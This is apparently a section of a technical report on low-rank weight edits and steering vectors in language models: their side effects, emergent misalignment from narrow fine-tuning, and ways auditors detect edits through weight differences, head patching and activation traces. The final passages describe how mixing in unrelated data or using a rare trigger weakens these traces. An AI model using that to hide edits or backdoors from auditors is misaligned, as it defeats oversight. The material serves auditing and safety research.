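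## What else does the edit change, and can it be detected?

An edit aimed at one behaviour can change others, because it works through directions and heads that the model also uses for other purposes. Suppose later layers read one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). An edit that adds (2, 0) to the residual stream raises the first reading by 2 and the second by 1.2. Adding (2, −1.5) instead would leave the second reading unchanged, but a designer can make this correction only for features they know about.

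Query-key edits also have side effects. In the three-token example, raising the third logit by 2 cuts the first token's attention weight from 0.67 to 0.42. The head then copies more than a third less from the first token, even if what it was copying had nothing to do with the target behaviour.

These changes can reach inputs far from the target because the edit is always present. Its contribution λ(xA)B is zero only if x is orthogonal to every column of A, and few inputs meet that condition exactly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied narrow fine-tuning in general and found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts from other domains.

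### Side effects of attention adapters

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured side effects directly. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without some distracting text, such as a user's wrong guess at the answer. They trained Gemma 3 27B against one problem at a time and tested it on others. Sycophancy in the table is relative to the original model. Frustration is a judge's score from 0 to 10, averaged over a conversation in which the user keeps rejecting the model's answers.

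| Training | Sycophancy | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 5.91 |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Against frustration | 0.94 | 0.54 |

The adapter that nearly eliminated the model's sycophancy changed only attention matrices, but it also raised its frustration score. Training against jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) used a different objective and improved both the sycophancy and frustration scores. All the trained models scored almost exactly the same as the original on two general tests, so a standard check of utility would have missed these changes.

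An edit can also suppress part of the target behaviour that the designer wanted to keep. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, gave models hints such as "I believe the answer is B". One of their methods trains rank-8 query and value adapters to keep attention patterns the same with and without the hint. On questions that Gemma 2 2B got wrong without a hint, this training cut the rate at which it followed wrong hints from 59 to 8 per cent, but it also cut the rate for correct hints from 66 to 12 per cent. The training objective rewards ignoring every hint, and four in five of the training hints were wrong.

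The edit's effect also depended on where the hint appeared, even though the edit was present on every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same method reduced how often the model followed wrong hints by 92 per cent when the hint came before the question, as in training, but by only 5 per cent when it came at the end of the prompt.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

The best-known side effect of a small edit is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow area starts giving harmful replies in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about subjects such as power and society.

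In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Emergent misalignment appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and a single rank-one adapter could produce it. They put that adapter on a feed-forward matrix that writes to the residual stream, so, like an output edit, it can only add a fixed direction with varying strength. One direction was therefore enough to change behaviour well beyond the training data.

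Later work confirms the effect but makes its size harder to state. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same replies are scored with a different judge or threshold. It therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a matched benign one and reports coherence and general ability alongside misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment with a single adapter. Most of the models' apparent quick recovery after a few good examples depended on differences in reply length. When lengths were matched, the models could be made misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

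A low-rank edit is not necessarily safer than full fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code both ways. A rank-32 adapter caused broad misalignment, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Rank-one training moved the model's activations slightly towards a misalignment direction (a cosine similarity of 0.17), and full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it (−0.10). Among the adapters, the effect depended on rank and learning rate.

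Steering vectors can produce a similar effect. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on insecure code and ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 6,000 programming prompts. They averaged the differences between the two models' activations and added that average to the original model's activations while it read a prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its reply. For one standard set of harmful requests, the table gives the percentage of replies that were both harmful and coherent.

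| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Vectors from models trained on secure code did not cause comparable increases, so the content of the training data mattered. Vectors from the medical, financial and sports datasets also raised the rate in Qwen3.5 27B.

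Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally the more severe risk, but their comparison favours that result because they added each vector at three times the size of the average shift that fine-tuning caused. In Llama, fine-tuning itself lowered the rate, so the steering result shows the possible effect of an exaggerated shift rather than the effect of the adapter. The test also differs from the open-ended questions used in 2025, and its results may partly reflect weaker refusals, which many kinds of fine-tuning and steering reportedly cause as a side effect.

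### One direction, several effects

Cao and colleagues also varied the strength of the vector in Qwen3.5 27B. The rate of harmful, coherent replies was 0.3 per cent at strength 1, 37.4 per cent at 2.5, 12.8 per cent at 3 and zero at 5. The average coherence score fell from 94 out of 100 at strength 1 to 4 at strength 5, where only 4 of 313 replies were coherent enough to count. Someone who tested only strengths 1 and 5 would have missed the much higher rates of harmful replies between them.

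Scaling or adding steering vectors can also change which task they steer towards. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, only one at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third one. Both results contradict the common assumption that a vector's direction represents one concept and its length represents the concept's intensity.

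Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that the behavior is possible, not that it is common. A critic could say that such vectors are unnatural and that a difference of averages would behave better. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that rules out his examples, and that trained vectors generally steer better than differences of averages.

Testing a weight edit at several values of λ is a sensible precaution, but even one value covers a range of strengths, because the amount the edit adds varies with the input. In layer 15 of GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, the mean amount was 0.93 times the standard deviation. If the amounts are normally distributed, the edit pushes about 18 per cent of tokens in the direction opposite to the mean, and pushes another 18 per cent by more than twice the mean. A tester therefore needs to record the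 amounts that the test prompts produce, because the results may not apply to a new kind of input that produces amounts outside that range.

### Comparing weights

Unlike an instruction in a prompt, a persistent edit leaves no text for an auditor to read. An auditor who has only the edited model can test its behaviour but has to guess which behaviours to test. Finding out what the edit changed generally requires the unedited model.

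| Comparison | What the auditor needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the weights | Both sets of weights | Which matrices changed, and along how many directions |
| Copy heads or layers between models | Both models, and prompts that bring out the behaviour | Which parts carry the behaviour |
| Compare activations on unrelated text | Access to both models' activations | The subject of narrow training |

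Subtracting the base weights from the edited ones gives λAB. For a rank-8 edit, this difference has at most eight non-zero singular values, while full fine-tuning can produce thousands. Rounding the edited weights obscures this pattern, but it may still be detectable. After rounding to BF16, the adapter for Nemotron-3.5 had a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with the trained version, so the part that didn't align with the trained adapter was about 3.7 times as large as the part that did.

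Suppose the matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, the surviving part of the edit has size 1, and the rounding errors have size 3.7. If the errors are independent, their largest singular value is about 2 × 3.7/√4,096, or 0.12. A rank-one edit has a singular value of 1, and a rank-32 edit spread evenly over its directions has singular values of 1/√32, or 0.18. Both would stand out from the rounding errors, although real rounding errors are not fully independent.

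A low-rank difference suggests that somebody used an adapter or a calculated edit, but it doesn't show what the edit was for. The auditor also needs the exact base model that was edited. If only an earlier version is available, the difference also includes the changes from all the training between the two versions, which may be far larger than the edit.

Changes to an attention head's separate weight matrices can cancel out, so it helps to compare the head's query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ and value-output product W_V W_O before and after the edit. Gupta and colleagues measured the relative change in each product for every head. They then averaged the heads' layer numbers, giving more weight to heads whose value-output product changed more.

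They also tested which layers mattered by copying the trained attention matrices into the original model, one block of layers at a time. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 25. The last four columns give the approximate share of the trained model's corrections that each block reproduces. The shares do not add up to 100 per cent because two blocks can each reproduce most of the corrections.

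| What training keeps the same | Average layer of change | 0–6 | 7–12 | 13–18 | 19–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 4.9 | 60% | 60% | 18% | 0% |
| Residual stream | 16.9 | 49% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| Output text | 19.9 | 49% | 71% | 29% | 3% |

The value-output changes in the last row are centred on layer 19.9, but layers 19 to 25 reproduce only 3 per cent of the corrections, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance. The average layer can also depend on training settings. For the residual-stream method, it was 10.0 instead of 16.9 when the learning rate was about a third as high.

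An auditor also has to test the model in the form people will use. Merging the adapters into BF16 weights changed the results of 48 of the 51 trained models by more than the tolerance Gupta and colleagues had set in advance.

### Copying heads between models

Causal patching tests what a component does by replacing its output during a run. To compare two models, an auditor runs both on the same prompt and copies the outputs of chosen heads from the base model into the edited one. If the unwanted behaviour disappears, those heads help produce it.

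One exploratory experiment examined a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained to give bad medical advice. A search selected 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. On 36 new medical questions, the altered model gave 3 safe answers and the base model gave 30. Copying the 17 heads from the base model raised the altered model's count of safe answers to 27, while removing a single direction raised it only to 10. The training had changed feed-forward weights, so these heads were passing on the effect of an edit made elsewhere. The size of the adapter's change to a component did not predict how much that component affected the behaviour (rank correlation −0.17).

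In the same experiment, multiple-choice scores suggested a larger change in behaviour than written answers did, which is a reason to read replies as well as scores. Adding the harmful direction to the base model reduced its average preference for safe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 to −0.2, but 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before and 12 with a random direction. These are small samples from one training run. The search also needed medical questions, so an auditor would already have to suspect that the harmful behaviour involved medicine.

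Patching can also target the residual stream. In Gemma 3 4B, Gautam and colleagues copied one activation from a middle layer of a consistency-trained model into the original. On questions where only the trained model resisted a wrong suggestion, this recovered 78 per cent of the gain in accuracy. The result fits their finding that the trained changes pass through the residual stream, where they can affect other behaviours.

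A related test shows whether an edit removed a mechanism or only weakened it. After training, Gupta and colleagues took a few heads known to carry information from hints to the answer in the original models, and replaced their outputs with those from a run without the hint. This corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the remaining errors that hints caused, compared with at most 12 per cent for random heads. The trained models still used the same heads, so the mechanism remained available to later training or a different prompt.

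### Traces in activations

Narrow training often leaves a trace in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each position. To interpret this average, they found the words it made the model most likely to produce, and they also added it to the fine-tuned model as a steering vector. Steered this way, a model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by talking about high-growth stocks.

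They then gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each model. It identified the general aim of the training for 91 per cent of 33 fine-tuned models, while an agent without the activation results did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. For more specific descriptions, the rates were 30 and 1 per cent. In a smaller test on models trained to believe false facts, the method worked about as well when it used the original pretrained model for comparison instead of the chat model that had been fine-tuned, so an auditor may not need the exact previous version.

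Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example shares a subject, adding the same shift everywhere reduces the training loss. When they replaced this part of the activations with the original model's, predictions of the training text got worse, and in the Qwen and Llama models, predictions of ordinary text improved.

But the trace is easy to weaken. Mixing in unrelated text greatly reduced it, and when half the training data was unrelated, the agent no longer identified the subject reliably. In some cases, the model also learned the intended facts less well. Broad training of the kind that produces chat models left little or no trace.

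The method should work best on edits that resemble a constant steering vector. A rank-one edit to a writing matrix adds a fixed direction in varying amounts, so the average shift at that layer is that direction times the average amount added. An edit that responds mainly to a rare trigger can therefore produce almost no average shift. If it adds 10 units on one token in 10,000 and almost nothing on the rest, the average shift is about 0.001 units, which the method is unlikely to detect using random web text.
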